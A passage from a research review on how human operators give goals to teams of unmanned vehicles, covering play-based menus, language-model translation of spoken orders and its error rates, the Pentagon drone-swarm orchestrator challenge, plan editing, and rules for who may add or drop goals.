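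No operator would want to specify every detail of a plan. Miller and colleagues give the example of a plan that sets an aircraft's flaps to 3.17 degrees at 13:42:27.16. The right setting becomes clear only a fraction of a second before the aircraft needs it, so a plan this detailed would be out of date before take-off. They note that the only practical examples of complete plans are records of missions already flown.

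### How the planner fills the gaps

The Playbook's planner expands an incomplete instruction by replacing general tasks with subtasks that would accomplish them, until it reaches actions that the vehicles' control software can handle. It also keeps track of fuel, time and other limited resources, since one choice may rule out another.

This lets the planner check the operator's choices during entry as well as at the end. The menu can then grey out options that earlier choices have made impossible. For example, if aircraft 2 has only enough fuel for forty minutes over the bridge and the operator asks for a one-hour watch, the planner could grey out "aircraft 2 alone" but still offer aircraft 2 with a relief aircraft.

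When several plans would work, the planner selects one based on how each would use resources. The interface displays the result, and the operator can retract a choice and try again. If no plan fits the instructions, the planner reports the reason.

Miller and colleagues describe a finished plan as feasible within the planner's knowledge of constraints. A planner with no information about fog may approve a bridge watch from an altitude where the cameras would see nothing. The planner also favors economical plans, though the operator might prefer to use more fuel for a better view.

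### The RoboFlag experiments

Miller and colleagues had not yet tested the Playbook with users in 2002. Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) ran the main early test, reported in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, using a simulated game of capture the flag called RoboFlag. Participants used a simple form of the Playbook to supervise up to eight robots and tried to take the flag of an opponent with the same number.

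In the first experiment, the opponent switched unpredictably between attack and defence. Participants won more often and finished sooner with the delegation interface. In the second, they did better when they could use both plays and manual control than with only one, although they reported a slightly higher workload.

*Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface* (Furukawa, 2005) describes the third experiment, which compared eight interfaces that differed in the kinds of commands they accepted and the number of robots a command could address. A waypoint command sent a robot to a location, and a play assigned it a behaviour, such as patrolling the border or circling in defence. A "superplay" combined several plays into an offensive, defensive or mixed strategy for a group.

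| Robots that one command could address | Waypoints only | Plays only | Superplays only | Choice of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Tested | Tested | | |
| The whole team | Tested | | Tested | |
| Any number the operator selected | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |

With four robots, participants performed better with the flexible interfaces in the bottom row than with the restricted ones above it, but this advantage disappeared with eight robots. They also found eight robots more work than four, and waypoints more work than plays.

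Furukawa, one of the researchers, suspected that the flexible interfaces had lost their advantage because choosing among so many options took too much effort. To test this, Furukawa simulated an operator's mental work a thousand times for each interface and team size. The simulated workload mostly matched the pattern of the participants' ratings and was high for the most flexible interface, especially with eight robots.

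This is weaker support than it may seem, because Furukawa built much of the pattern into the model. Furukawa assumed that decisions take longer when there are more options and that, for most commands, the operator is twice as likely to have to step in with eight robots as with four. The model also underestimated the workload of commanding the whole team at once until Furukawa changed an assumption. The simulation therefore shows that the explanation is consistent with the ratings, but other explanations may be too.

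In *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, a later account of the Playbook, Miller and Parasuraman conclude that delegation can improve performance while keeping workload manageable. The results with eight robots suggest that this depends on the size of the team and how many choices the operator has to make. DARPA's target of five or more vehicles fell between the two team sizes in the experiment. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, call the evidence preliminary. They point out that automation is more predictable when the operator decides when to use it, but that making this decision adds to the operator's work. They wanted to know whether the benefits would last under heavy workload and stress.

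Commanding robots one at a time would leave operators with fewer choices, but *Mixed-initiative multirobot control in USAR*, a chapter on urban search and rescue, argues that in a cooperative task they would have to predict and synchronise the robots' actions themselves, which makes errors more likely. A group play includes some of that coordination.

### When no play fits

A play can only contain what its designers thought of. Suppose an aircraft finds the walker on the wrong side of a river and the operator wants it to lead the walker to the bridge. If the menu offers only "search", "track" and "watch", the operator can't enter that goal. The operator may pick the closest option, and the planner will then produce a good plan for that option instead of the task the operator intended.

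The usual reply is that operators can adjust and combine plays. Miller, Draper and colleagues (2013) argue in *Enabling Dynamic Delegation Interactions with Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* that a delegation interface should aim for all the flexibility of a human supervisor. In the valley, the operator could order the aircraft to fly slowly from the walker towards the bridge through a series of waypoints, then save the sequence as a new play. The second RoboFlag experiment gives this reply some support, since participants did better when they could mix plays with manual control.

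The early prototypes were less flexible than this. Operators could not create new top-level plays, and Miller's later account lists prohibitions, such as "do not fly through this valley", among the features the designers still had to add. Combining plays also takes time, which an operator probably won't have in an unforeseen situation. Miller suggests keeping general priorities as a fallback for unfamiliar situations. These would help the planner choose among its available actions but would not add new ones, such as leading a person on foot.

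### IMPACT and the NATO demonstrations

IMPACT, a prototype control station from the US Air Force Research Laboratory and its partners, lets one operator use plays to defend a simulated military base with air, ground and sea-surface vehicles. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022) gives the example of an operator calling for air surveillance of a building. One program recommends a vehicle, taking account of travel time and fuel, another finds a route that avoids no-fly zones, and a third monitors the play and alerts the operator if the vehicle will be late. The operator can accept these choices or specify more, such as which sensor to use.

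IMPACT also keeps the operator's tasks separate from the plays that carry them out. The operator might call several plays for one task, such as investigating a threat. The Task Manager interface arranges tasks in rows by priority. In the original version, clicking on a task opened a window showing the message that had prompted it, its age, its subtasks and which of them were complete.

Twenty-four participants used the Task Manager in a study of teamwork, half with a human teammate and half with an autonomous one. On a five-point scale, they gave it an average of 4.46 for putting tasks in an appropriate order and 4.42 for making the next steps clear. But they disliked having to open a window to see how much of a task was complete. They also wanted clearer links between tasks and plays, and a way to see at a glance who was responsible for what.

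Frost and colleagues redesigned the display to show progress in a bar under each task, give a task and its plays the same colour, and sort tasks into columns by the person or program responsible. They had not yet tested the new version. The scores for the old version are opinions about a single design, so they do not show how much a task list improves performance. The complaints are more useful to a designer because they show that the right information can be in a list but still be too hard to find.

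A NATO research group, HFM-170, looked at a wider range of interfaces. Over about three years, it brought together fifteen demonstrations from eight countries, many of them using real vehicles. They included delegation control in the United States, switching between ground vehicles in Sweden, swarms in France and dividing work among operators in Portugal. Draper and van Breda, who introduce the group's report, expected operators of more autonomous vehicles to face the new problem of quickly judging whether a vehicle's own decision suited the whole mission. They wanted interface guidelines in place before NATO countries bought such vehicles in large numbers.

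The group found it harder to combine the research than to collect it. Countries kept their own research priorities and had no extra money for joint work, and only one demonstration, by the Netherlands and the United States, became fully collaborative. The group considered several frameworks for relating the projects. The fifteen demonstrations can show that many approaches are workable, but they used different vehicles and tasks, so they can't be used to judge whether plays are better than another form of goal entry.

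### Two ways to enter the bridge watch

In the valley, the operator typed "Keep one aircraft over the bridge until the search ends." Suppose that the interface accepts only structured entries. The operator could use a menu:

> Play: watch a point. Location: bridge. Aircraft: 1. Start: 14:00. End: 15:00. Priority: below search.

Or the operator could draw on the map:

> Circle: 200 metres around the bridge. Aircraft inside: always at least 1. End: when cancelled.

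When one of the searching aircraft fails at 14:30, the planner using the menu entry moves the aircraft at the bridge to the search, because the search has a higher priority. With the map entry, that aircraft stays at the bridge if the planner treats "always" as a hard constraint. The search then either finishes at 15:15 or leaves two strips uncovered at 15:00.

The menu entry also replaces "until the search ends" with a time. If the operator had ranked the watch above the search and let the search finish late, the watch would still have stopped at 15:00, fifteen minutes before the search ended. The map entry would not stop the watch early, but it sets no end, so the aircraft would keep taking turns over the bridge after the search was over.

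The circle sets how close an aircraft must stay, but an aircraft could remain inside it with its camera pointed at a neighbouring strip. Neither entry includes the purpose of the watch, which is to see the walker if they cross the bridge. A designer could add a field for camera coverage, but every new field gives the operator another decision.

### Checks, previews, lists and cancellation

The interface should check whether a goal is feasible before showing it as accepted. The Playbook did this for resources such as fuel. *Supervisory Presentation for Research, Information, Integration and Testing (SPRINT)* (Hughes, Rothwell and colleagues, 2015) describes a US Air Force tool for rules that involve time. An operator escorting a convoy builds statements in English from prepared parts, and the software converts them into temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "always" and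 "until". Such a language can express "until the search ends", which the menu could not. A model checker can then test plans against the objectives, constraints and rules of engagement. It works on a simplified model of the vehicles' possible states, so its results cover only what the model includes.

The interface should also preview a plan's consequences, because a feasible plan may not be what the operator wants. The Playbook could show a timeline of each aircraft's activities. For the bridge watch, the preview should also cover likely failures. A line such as "If one aircraft fails, the bridge watch stops first" would show the operator the effect of the menu's priority setting while there is still time to change it or adjust the planner's weights.

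The preview should include both the plan and the facts behind it. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which participants matched friendly units to enemy targets. Some saw only the possible pairs and facts such as the distances between units. Others saw all the pairs ranked, only the best three, or a single recommendation. Correct recommendations made decisions faster and more accurate. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell sharply for everyone who had received a ranking or recommendation, but not for those who had only the facts. The drop was larger when the advice was right 80 percent of the time than when it was right 60 percent, probably because people relied on it more.

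After the operator accepts a goal, it should appear in a list of active goals with its current status. The IMPACT participants' complaints suggest that the status should be visible without another click and that each goal should be clearly linked to the vehicles working on it. For the bridge, "last seen at 14:32" would be a better status than "watch active" because the operator could notice from it that the watch had failed.

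Support for easy cancellation comes more from how people use plays than from any direct test. Furukawa gives the example of an operator who assigns a strategy to the whole team, sees that it no longer suits the situation and moves some robots to another play. The operator should therefore be able to withdraw part of a team without cancelling everything. If a task has led to several plays, cancelling it should either stop them all or let the operator choose which to keep. Otherwise vehicles may keep working towards a goal that is no longer listed.

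The interface also has to show what the vehicles will do next. If the operator cancels the bridge watch at 14:30, aircraft 2 could join the search, return to base or keep circling until it receives another order. The cancel button may not end the watch unless the operator can force the change.

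## What changes when goals are given in plain language?

Plain language lets operators ask for almost anything, not just the goals a menu's designers thought of, but software then has to translate each request into a form a planner can use. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) argues that operators of drone swarms now do this translation themselves, and that it is slow and error-prone under pressure. A language model can do it instead, but it also makes mistakes, which the operator may not notice.

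### What one sentence leaves open

If the operator in the valley says, "Watch the bridge and tell me if anything moves," a colleague on the search would probably understand, but a planner would need much more information.

| What the planner needs | What the sentence gives | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| Place | "the bridge" | The deck alone, or the paths at both ends too |
| Aircraft | Nothing | Any one of the four, or several in turn |
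| Closeness of the watch | "watch" | Constant circling, or a pass every ten minutes |
| Start and end | Nothing | From now until the search ends, or until the operator cancels |
| Trigger | "anything moves" | A person, a deer, a branch or the river |
| Certainty | Nothing | Every possible sighting, or only clear ones |
| Form of the report | "tell me" | A spoken alert, a picture or a line in a log, once or every time |
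| Next step | Nothing | Stay over the bridge, or follow whatever moved |
| Priority | Nothing | Above or below the search |
| Limits | Nothing | The ridge limit presumably still holds |

Some of these gaps are harmless, since the operator probably doesn't care which aircraft goes. Others matter a great deal: an aircraft that follows the first deer leaves the bridge unwatched, and one that takes "anything" literally will report the river all afternoon. A menu with fields for the end time and the priority would have made the operator think about both, whereas it is easy to leave them out of a sentence without noticing.

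### From sound to a checked goal

Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, describe a chain that turns speech into orders for up to five drones in three teams. A speech recogniser transcribes the operator's words. A small language model on a local computer then interprets the transcript and produces a record with four parts:

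c = (i, t, p, k)

The intent i must be either "unknown" or one of thirteen actions, such as "inspect", "survey", "suspend" and "abort". The target t is a drone or team, p holds details such as a location, and k is the model's confidence in its interpretation, from 0 to 1.

The bridge order fits this record badly. The intent is probably "inspect" and the location is the bridge, but the operator named no drone. "Tell me if anything moves" matches none of the thirteen intents, so it would have to go in p as a detail or be left out.

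Fixed rules, not the model, then decide what happens to the record. They reject an intent that the drone cannot carry out in its present condition, such as landing when it is already on the ground. If no drone or more than one drone could be the target, the system asks the operator. The rest depends on two thresholds:

- **k below θ_confirm:** ask the operator to repeat the order
- **k from θ_confirm up to θ_exec:** ask the operator to confirm it
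- **k at or above θ_exec:** carry it out, unless it is critical

Critical orders, such as aborting the mission, need confirmation however confident the model is. The model also lowers its confidence score, k, by at least 0.1 whenever it corrects the transcript. The confidence thresholds protect the operator only if the model is less confident when it is wrong.

Other systems let the language model write more of the plan. In *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026), a safety filter first screens the order. The model then turns the order into a behaviour tree, a branching program of actions and conditions that robots can run. Finally, a parser, an ordinary program with fixed rules, rejects any tree that is badly formed or uses an action outside an approved list.

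Majeed and Majid tested one model on 50 orders. Without examples in its instructions, the model produced no trees that the parser would accept. Training on 2,063 synthetic pairs of orders and trees raised the share of accepted trees to 72 percent, and adding two worked examples raised it to 98 percent. The parser checks only a tree's form and the actions in it, so it would accept a tree that sent the swarm to the wrong bridge.

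The system also needs a safe response when the model fails. *SkySim* (2026), a simulator in which a language model converts orders into coordinates, holds the drones at the previous command's position if the model's output is malformed or arrives too late. Holding position is sensible for the drones, but an operator who gets no error message may believe they are following the new order.

### How often do models misread orders?

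To test their chain, Ameri and colleagues generated spoken orders in 14 synthetic voices with 11 accents, then added background noise. They compared a plain version of the language model with one told to correct mix-ups between words that sound alike.

| Audio | Sound-alike correction | Intent correct | Drone or team correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | No | 84.8% | 57.4% | 50.6% |
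| Clean | Yes | 91.5% | 75.4% | 70.5% |
| Noisy | No | 76.0% | 51.3% | 42.5% |
| Noisy | Yes | 84.6% | 70.4% | 62.9% |

The system was worse at identifying which drones should act than what they should do. The speech recogniser wrote "two" as "too" and "red" as "read", and it once turned "Drone four, zoom" into "Drone person". Correcting the transcripts helped most in noisy conditions, and could recover "show feed" from "Sophie".

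Ameri and colleagues call a failure catastrophic when the system wrongly issues a critical order. The rate of these failures fell from 32.0 to 7.4 percent in clean audio and from 41.4 to 15.3 percent in noise. Under their rules, each of these orders should have waited for confirmation, but the test had no operators who could refuse. The rates therefore better indicate how many mistakes a confirmation step would have to catch than how many missions would fail.

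These results are also a poor guide to performance on real speech. The researchers deliberately left the drone's name out of 15 percent of orders and corrupted another 5 percent, and some of the synthetic speech was hard even for people to understand. But real operators hesitate, correct themselves and talk over one another.

Some of the model's errors were unrelated to sound. It confused "abort", which sends a drone home or makes it land, with "suspend", which makes it hover. The instruction "Stop what you are doing" could mean either.

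*Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (2025) reports a similar problem with a robot-team planner. The planner's language model sorted 90 orders into new tasks, priority changes and obstacle reports, and got seven wrong. It mistook "There is a new situation near (7, 15) that needs attention" for an obstacle report. A planner that acted on this mistake might route robots around the place where the operator wanted to send one.

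Longer orders are also harder for language models. In *EduSim-LLM* (2026), a teaching platform with simulated robots, programs written by a language model ran successfully for all 36 simple instructions, 34 of 36 composite instructions and 32 of 36 complex ones. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (Iannoli, Sciullo and Gigli, 2026) tested six general-purpose models on four simulated drone missions. Even on simple tasks, the models were unreliable without extra software to connect them to the drones' actual state and support them during execution.

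### Asking, looking and guessing

When an order is incomplete, the software can ask the operator, look for the answer itself or guess. Guessing is most dangerous when the order leaves out a constraint. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of software agents, removed parts of the agents' instructions or made them vague. When the goal was unclear, the share of tasks that agents completed fell by 57.2 percentage points. When a constraint was missing, they completed slightly more tasks than with full instructions, but every completed run broke the constraint.

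An operator would notice the first kind of failure because the work stops. But when a constraint is missing, the systems finish the task without any warning. If the valley operator forgets to mention the ridge, the search may end early and look like a success.

Asking the user to clarify an unclear request can help a lot, if the user answers. *OntoPlan* (2026), a planner for robots, asks about unclear requests before it starts planning. On ten ambiguous tasks, it reached the goal in eight when a user answered its questions, and in one when every question got the same automatic reply. Ten tasks are too few to estimate a precise success rate, but the difference is large.

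A robot can sometimes fill in what a request leaves out by exploring its surroundings. In *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (2026), a robot that did this succeeded in 86.7 percent of trials, against 20 percent for a simpler method and 93.3 percent for a version that received complete instructions. It took 1.3 times as long as the fully instructed version and nearly twice as many actions. It could still misunderstand the purpose of a request. When a user needed something to carry a robot outside, it suggested a packing box instead of a cart.

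An aircraft could observe whether the bridge has one path or two, but not whether the operator cares about deer.

Asking for clarification can also go wrong. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with missing information, used a language model to grade the agents' questions. The study found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38 percent of the trials in which it asked anything, while Google's Gemini models asked for too little in 31 percent of theirs. Agents may also never stop asking. In *Clarify Before Executing* (2026), which tested agents that operate 3D software, 41.7 percent of the failures on vague requests came from agents that got stuck instead of settling on a task.

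### Read-back and release

In a read-back, the system repeats an order so that the operator can correct it before releasing it to the planner. Pilots do the same with instructions from air traffic control. If the system just repeats "watch the bridge and tell me if anything moves", the operator learns that it heard the words but not how it understood them. A more useful read-back would state the interpretation:

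> Aircraft 2 circles within 200 metres of the bridge until the search ends. It sends alerts only for people. If another aircraft fails, the bridge watch stops first.

The operator can now object to the last sentence, which the software added. A read-back like this would also expose the confusion over "stop", because "return to base" and "hover" are hard to mistake for each other.

Reading back every order in full could take longer than using a menu. Ameri and colleagues save time by requiring confirmation only when an order is critical or the model's confidence is low. But if the model's confidence is high and it misreads an ordinary order, such as which bridge to inspect, the drones receive the misread order without confirmation.

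### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge

The US military is paying companies to build an interface of this kind. On 13 January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, launched the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* notes that earlier Navy projects with groups of unmanned vehicles used only simple or choreographed manoeuvres.

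*DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced up to $100 million in awards. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, director of the warfare group, wanted people to give commands in plain language, stating "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities", instead of clicking through menus. Effects correspond to what this account calls goals. Operators may choose any words, but the information Donovan asked for would fit in a form with four fields.

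Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* describes the guidance to companies. One sample order is for vehicles to stay in place and save battery "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo", but it doesn't define a threat or specify what the vehicles should do if one crosses. Voice control would leave soldiers' hands and eyes free for other things, but a battlefield is a very noisy place to dictate an order.

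The guidance also requires the orchestrator to keep working when radio links fail and to show the operator accurately what communications are available, "preventing false assumptions of control". An operator who has lost the link can no longer answer a clarifying question or correct an order already released.

Companies had until 25 January to apply and had to be ready to start testing within ten days of selection. The contest would then run for about six months in increasingly difficult stages, and companies that failed a stage would leave. TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* named SpaceX and xAI among the entrants.

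OpenAI joined as a partner of two selected companies. According to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), its technology would only translate commanders' speech into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. This boundary may be hard to keep, because translating "threat" into something a drone can detect influences what the drone will react to.

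Google's proposal was successful, but the company withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, as Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported. Anthropic also applied but was not selected, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*.

On 19 November, ten months after the launch, the department announced that it had advanced the programme (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). It promised results when the challenge is complete. A Navy official involved in the programme expected the software to reduce operators' workload, but the announcement included no figures for workload or misread orders.

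### Editing a plan for a team of agents

Operators can also use plain language to change an existing plan. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied this with AMBIPOM, a prototype in which an orchestrator assigns subtasks to four language-model agents. One agent writes code, and the others handle mathematics, web searches and everyday reasoning.

AMBIPOM displays the plan as a graph. Each box is a subtask for one agent, and each arrow carries a result from one box to the next. The arrows never form a loop, so each subtask can run after the ones whose results it needs. For example, a plan to find the average number of chapters in the *Harry Potter* books might include subtasks for listing the books, looking up the chapters in each and calculating the average.

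He and colleagues sort the ways of changing such a plan along three axes.

| Axis | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | Semantic: describe the change in words | Structural: edit the graph directly |
| Scope | Global: the whole plan | Targeted: a selected part |
| Level | Low: add, delete or change one box or arrow | High: merge or split boxes, which takes several small edits |

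Let P₀ be the old plan, P′ the new one, S₀ the part the user has selected, and Δ the user's edits or words. The update is then

- **structural:** P′ = apply_ops(P₀, Δ)
- **semantic and global:** P′ = planner(P₀, Δ)
- **semantic and targeted:** P′ = planner(S₀, Δ) ⊕ (P₀ \ S₀)

In a structural update, the software makes exactly the edits the user specified. In a global update, the language model rewrites the whole plan and may alter parts the user never mentioned. In a targeted update, the software gives the model only the selected part, then joins the result to the rest of the plan, which stays unchanged. The new part must therefore accept the same inputs and produce the same outputs as the old one.

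In the valley, a global request to "watch the bridge more closely" could also rearrange the search. A targeted request would leave the search plan unchanged, but the model might lack the information that the search needs the aircraft it has just assigned to the bridge.

#### The study with 13 people

Thirteen people from one industrial research lab each repaired eight faulty plans, four with AMBIPOM and four with a simpler version. About half the group started with each. This within-subject design compares people with themselves, so differences in skill between participants matter less. The simpler version offered only global text requests and small manual edits. AMBIPOM added targeted requests and tools for merging and splitting boxes, some of which used a language model.

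Participants reached the right answer in 37 of 52 tasks (71.2 percent) with the simpler version, which lacked AMBIPOM's extra tools, and in 33 of 52 (63.5 percent) with AMBIPOM. Times were almost the same, at just over eight minutes. Participants rated the mental effort of editing the graph at 3.9 out of 7 with AMBIPOM and 4.4 with the simpler version.

Participants found text requests less work than editing the graph, but felt that direct edits matched their intentions better. One compared global replanning to "rolling a dice". Most made broad changes in words and then fixed details by hand. Their messages were more like instructions than goals, since 169 of 178 told the planner what to do, such as to split a particular box, instead of describing what was wrong.

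Late in the sessions, tired participants began accepting plausible results without checking them. They rated their trust in the automatic merge and split tools at 5.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.6 for language models in general before the study. These ratings concern different things, so the difference doesn't show how much trust grew, but the decline in checking was observed directly.

A sample this small can reveal ways of working and problems with an interface, but it cannot show that the extra tools make plans worse, because a difference of four tasks could easily be chance. It also provides little evidence about newcomers, since every participant used language models daily or constantly. The tasks were arithmetic problems and questions that needed web searches, such as the average tuition at leading universities. Unlike directing vehicles, they involved nothing that moved while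 participants worked.

#### The benchmark of broken plans

To test how well models follow such requests, He and colleagues damaged 200 correct plans in known ways to make 1,150 broken ones. Each broken plan came with an instruction for reversing the damage. For one set of mathematics problems, they ran the repaired plans to check for the right answer.

| What the model received and produced | Revisions that were valid | Correct answers in mathematics |
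|---|---|---|
| Whole plan, rewritten in full | 1,150 of 1,150 | 84.0% |
| Selected part only | 1,122 of 1,150 | 54.5% |
| Selected part, with the whole plan as background | 1,134 of 1,150 | 65.7% |
| Whole plan, changed through a list of edits | 197 of 250 | 55.3% |

The last row excludes answers from invalid revisions, so it overstates how well lists of edits performed. Targeted requests protected the rest of the plan, as intended, but often failed to repair the selected part. When the plan lacked a step, global rewriting led to the right answer 86.0 percent of the time, compared with 12.8 percent for targeted rewriting. When one step's description needed changing, targeted rewriting did slightly better, at 90.0 percent compared with 86.0 percent for global rewriting.

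The global and targeted instructions differed in more than scope. The global ones named the boxes to change, while the targeted ones used phrases like "the selected region". With targeted instructions, the model also usually received less of the plan. Giving it the whole plan as background recovered part of the loss.

He and colleagues also tried 51 faulty plans that an older model had produced on its own. Global revision led to correct answers for 20 of them, and targeted revision did so for one. Another language model chose the part to revise and wrote the request, so some targeted revisions may have failed because it chose the wrong part.

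### Combining sentences and forms

A menu records the operator's choice exactly but offers only the goals its designers included. Operators can state other goals in plain language, but the software may misread them, and operators may leave out a limit that a form would have prompted them to enter. It is plausible that plain language needs little training, but the AMBIPOM study can't confirm this because its participants were experienced.

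Operators can express a wider range of goals in plain language. *Compositional Coordination for Multi-Robot Teams with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that could generate movements missing from its library of behaviours, as well as new formations and conditions such as how long to follow a target. CommandSwarm's parser, by contrast, would reject any action not on its list. The designer has to choose between accepting unfamiliar requests and having a short list of actions that people can check in advance.

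One way to combine the methods is to let the operator speak, have the model fill in a form, and show the result on the map before release. For the bridge, the operator would say the sentence, see a 200-metre circle and an end time of 15:00, and change the time to "when the search ends". The operator could state the goal quickly, and the planner would still receive one that software can check. AMBIPOM's participants worked in a similar way when they made a broad change in words and then fixed the details by hand.

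In their study, though, having more ways to edit did not produce better plans. A completed form also does not prevent mistakes if a tired operator approves it without reading it. He and colleagues recommend previews of each change and automatic warnings when parts of the plan no longer fit together. An interface could also highlight the fields the model inferred, so the operator checks "people only" and "below search" before the location, which came from the order.

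None of these experiments had operators give the same goals to a robot team by voice, by menu and by both, so the size of any advantage is unknown. A combined interface would also be limited to the goals its form includes. If an operator asks for a robot to lead the walker to the bridge, the model may choose "track" as the closest match, as an operator with a menu might. An "unknown" option, like the one Ameri and colleagues provide, would let the software notify the operator that it can't accept the goal.

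## Who may add, change or drop a goal?

An operator who enters a goal expects it to stay in force until the vehicles achieve it or the operator cancels it. But software that replans may need to add a goal of its own or drop an existing one. Engineers at QinetiQ, a British defence research company, met this problem when they built software to control teams of unmanned aircraft. *Whose Goal is it anyway?* (Baxter and Richards, 2010) describes the rules the system followed and the difficulties people had with it.

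QinetiQ tested its agent software in flight as well as in simulators. FlightGlobal's *RAF fighter pilot controls four strike aircraft* describes a test in which the pilot of a Tornado fighter sent a group of four unmanned combat aircraft to find and attack simulated moving targets. One of the four was an airliner standing in for an unmanned aircraft, and the other three were simulated. The group organised its own search and sent pictures to the cockpit, while the pilot ranked the targets and authorised the attacks. The test pilot, Squadron Leader Andy Blythe, found this no harder than operating a targeting pod, a sensor that fighters already carry, but that is one expert's opinion and concerns workload more than authority.

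### The path of an order

The software consists of several agents, each with its own job. Suppose the operator in the valley used it to order the search.

1. The user agent takes the order from the interface and passes it on as a goal for the team. It also brings questions and reports back to the operator.
2. A group agent divides the goal into tasks for the vehicles and coordinates them.
3. Specialist planners work out parts of the plan for the group agent, such as routes.
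4. A vehicle agent for each aircraft carries out that aircraft's tasks and reports the results.

The group agent is the orchestrator and has a good deal of freedom. It can redistribute the remaining work without consulting anyone if an aircraft fails. An aircraft receives much the same task whether the operator ordered it or the software proposed it. The agents can treat these tasks differently only if each goal includes a record of where it came from.

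### Operator-specified, delegated and internal goals

Baxter and Richards distinguish three kinds of goal by their origin.

| Kind of goal | Who sets it | What the system may do with it | Example in the valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator-specified | The operator | It must pursue the goal and report success or impossibility | Search the whole valley |
| Delegated | The system proposes it, and the operator may have to approve | It may drop the goal again | Track a person whom a camera has detected |
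| Internal | The system | It may set, change and drop the goal without asking | Fly to the start of the next strip |

The first rule is easy to apply when a single goal becomes impossible. If fog covers the bridge, the system must report that it can no longer keep watch. The failure at 14:30 is harder, because the three remaining aircraft could still finish the search on time or keep watching the bridge, but not both. The software has to test the operator's goals together, because testing each one separately would find nothing to report.

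Freedom over internal goals can also cause trouble, as it did when aircraft 2 kept widening its circle around the bridge.

Delegated goals are the most ambiguous. An operator who has approved tracking a person will probably think of it as an order from then on. But if the software still classes the goal as its own proposal, it may drop the goal when something more useful comes up. Designers therefore have to decide whether approval turns a delegated goal into an operator-specified one.

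### Authority as a contract

The approval a delegated goal needs depends on how much authority the operator has given the software. The QinetiQ system uses a scale called PACT (pilot authorisation and control of tasks), which came out of a UK Ministry of Defence project on computer assistance for fighter pilots. *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition* (Taylor, Brown and Dickson, 2002) describes the scale's six levels.

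| Level | Name | What the computer does | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Commanded | Nothing on its own | Has full authority |
| 1 | At call | Gives advice if the pilot asks | Has full authority |
| 2 | Advisory | Offers advice unasked | Accepts the advice or not |
| 3 | In support | Offers advice, and acts if authorised | Authorises the action |
| 4 | Direct support | Acts unless the pilot revokes the action | Can revoke it |
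| 5 | Automatic | Acts by itself | Can interrupt |

Taylor and colleagues treat each setting as a contract between pilot and computer. Before take-off, the pilot decides which level applies to each task and which circumstances may change it, so, as with plays, somebody has to foresee those circumstances. In one of their examples, the pilot sets the release of chaff, material that confuses enemy radar, to level 5. If less than 30 percent of the chaff remains, the level may fall to 4, 2 or 0, but not to 3 or 1. The software can therefore change its own authority in flight, but only in ways the pilot has already accepted.

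Permissions that people can change during a mission require less foresight. Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer (2020), in *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, describe such permissions for DroneResponse, a rescue system they are developing with emergency responders. One drone is allowed to start tracking a possible victim immediately, while another must first ask a person to confirm the sighting. The operator might withdraw the first drone's permission in weather that its image-recognition software has not been suitably trained for.

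PACT specifies who may start an action but is much less specific about who may end one. At level 4, an aircraft may begin tracking a person unless the operator objects, but the level does not specify whether the aircraft may later stop tracking without asking. The system therefore also needs the rules about kinds of goal.

### Consent and exception

Level 3 of PACT is management by consent, in which the system acts only after the operator approves. Level 4 is management by exception, in which it acts unless the operator objects in time. The difference matters most when the operator does not respond. Suppose an aircraft's camera detects somebody while the operator is on the telephone. The aircraft continues its search under management by consent but starts tracking the person under management by exception.

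*Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found that they strongly preferred consent, most often because they wanted control. Their preference shifted towards exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical. These conditions can conflict in an emergency, when time is short but tasks are highly critical. The survey also found that automation had surprised 78.2 percent of the pilots at some point.

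Experiments have not shown which method works better. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, summarise two experiments by Ruff and colleagues in which people supervised up to four simulated aircraft. Consent gave the best performance and the best awareness of the situation in the first experiment, but the second showed no difference.

Cummings and Mitchell ran their own experiment with 12 people, each supervising four simulated aircraft that had to strike targets at set times. Each participant used one of four displays:

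- a table of the schedule
- the schedule as a coloured timeline
- a timeline that also warned of busy periods and suggested moving a strike
- a timeline with software that armed and fired the weapons, after giving the operator up to 30 seconds to veto

Each participant did one session with 7 unexpected events and another with 13. The displays made no significant difference in the quieter session. In the busier one, the group that received suggestions scored lowest, and the other three groups did not differ significantly. The group with suggestions kept asking to move strikes to prevent busy periods that might never occur, and neglected more urgent work.

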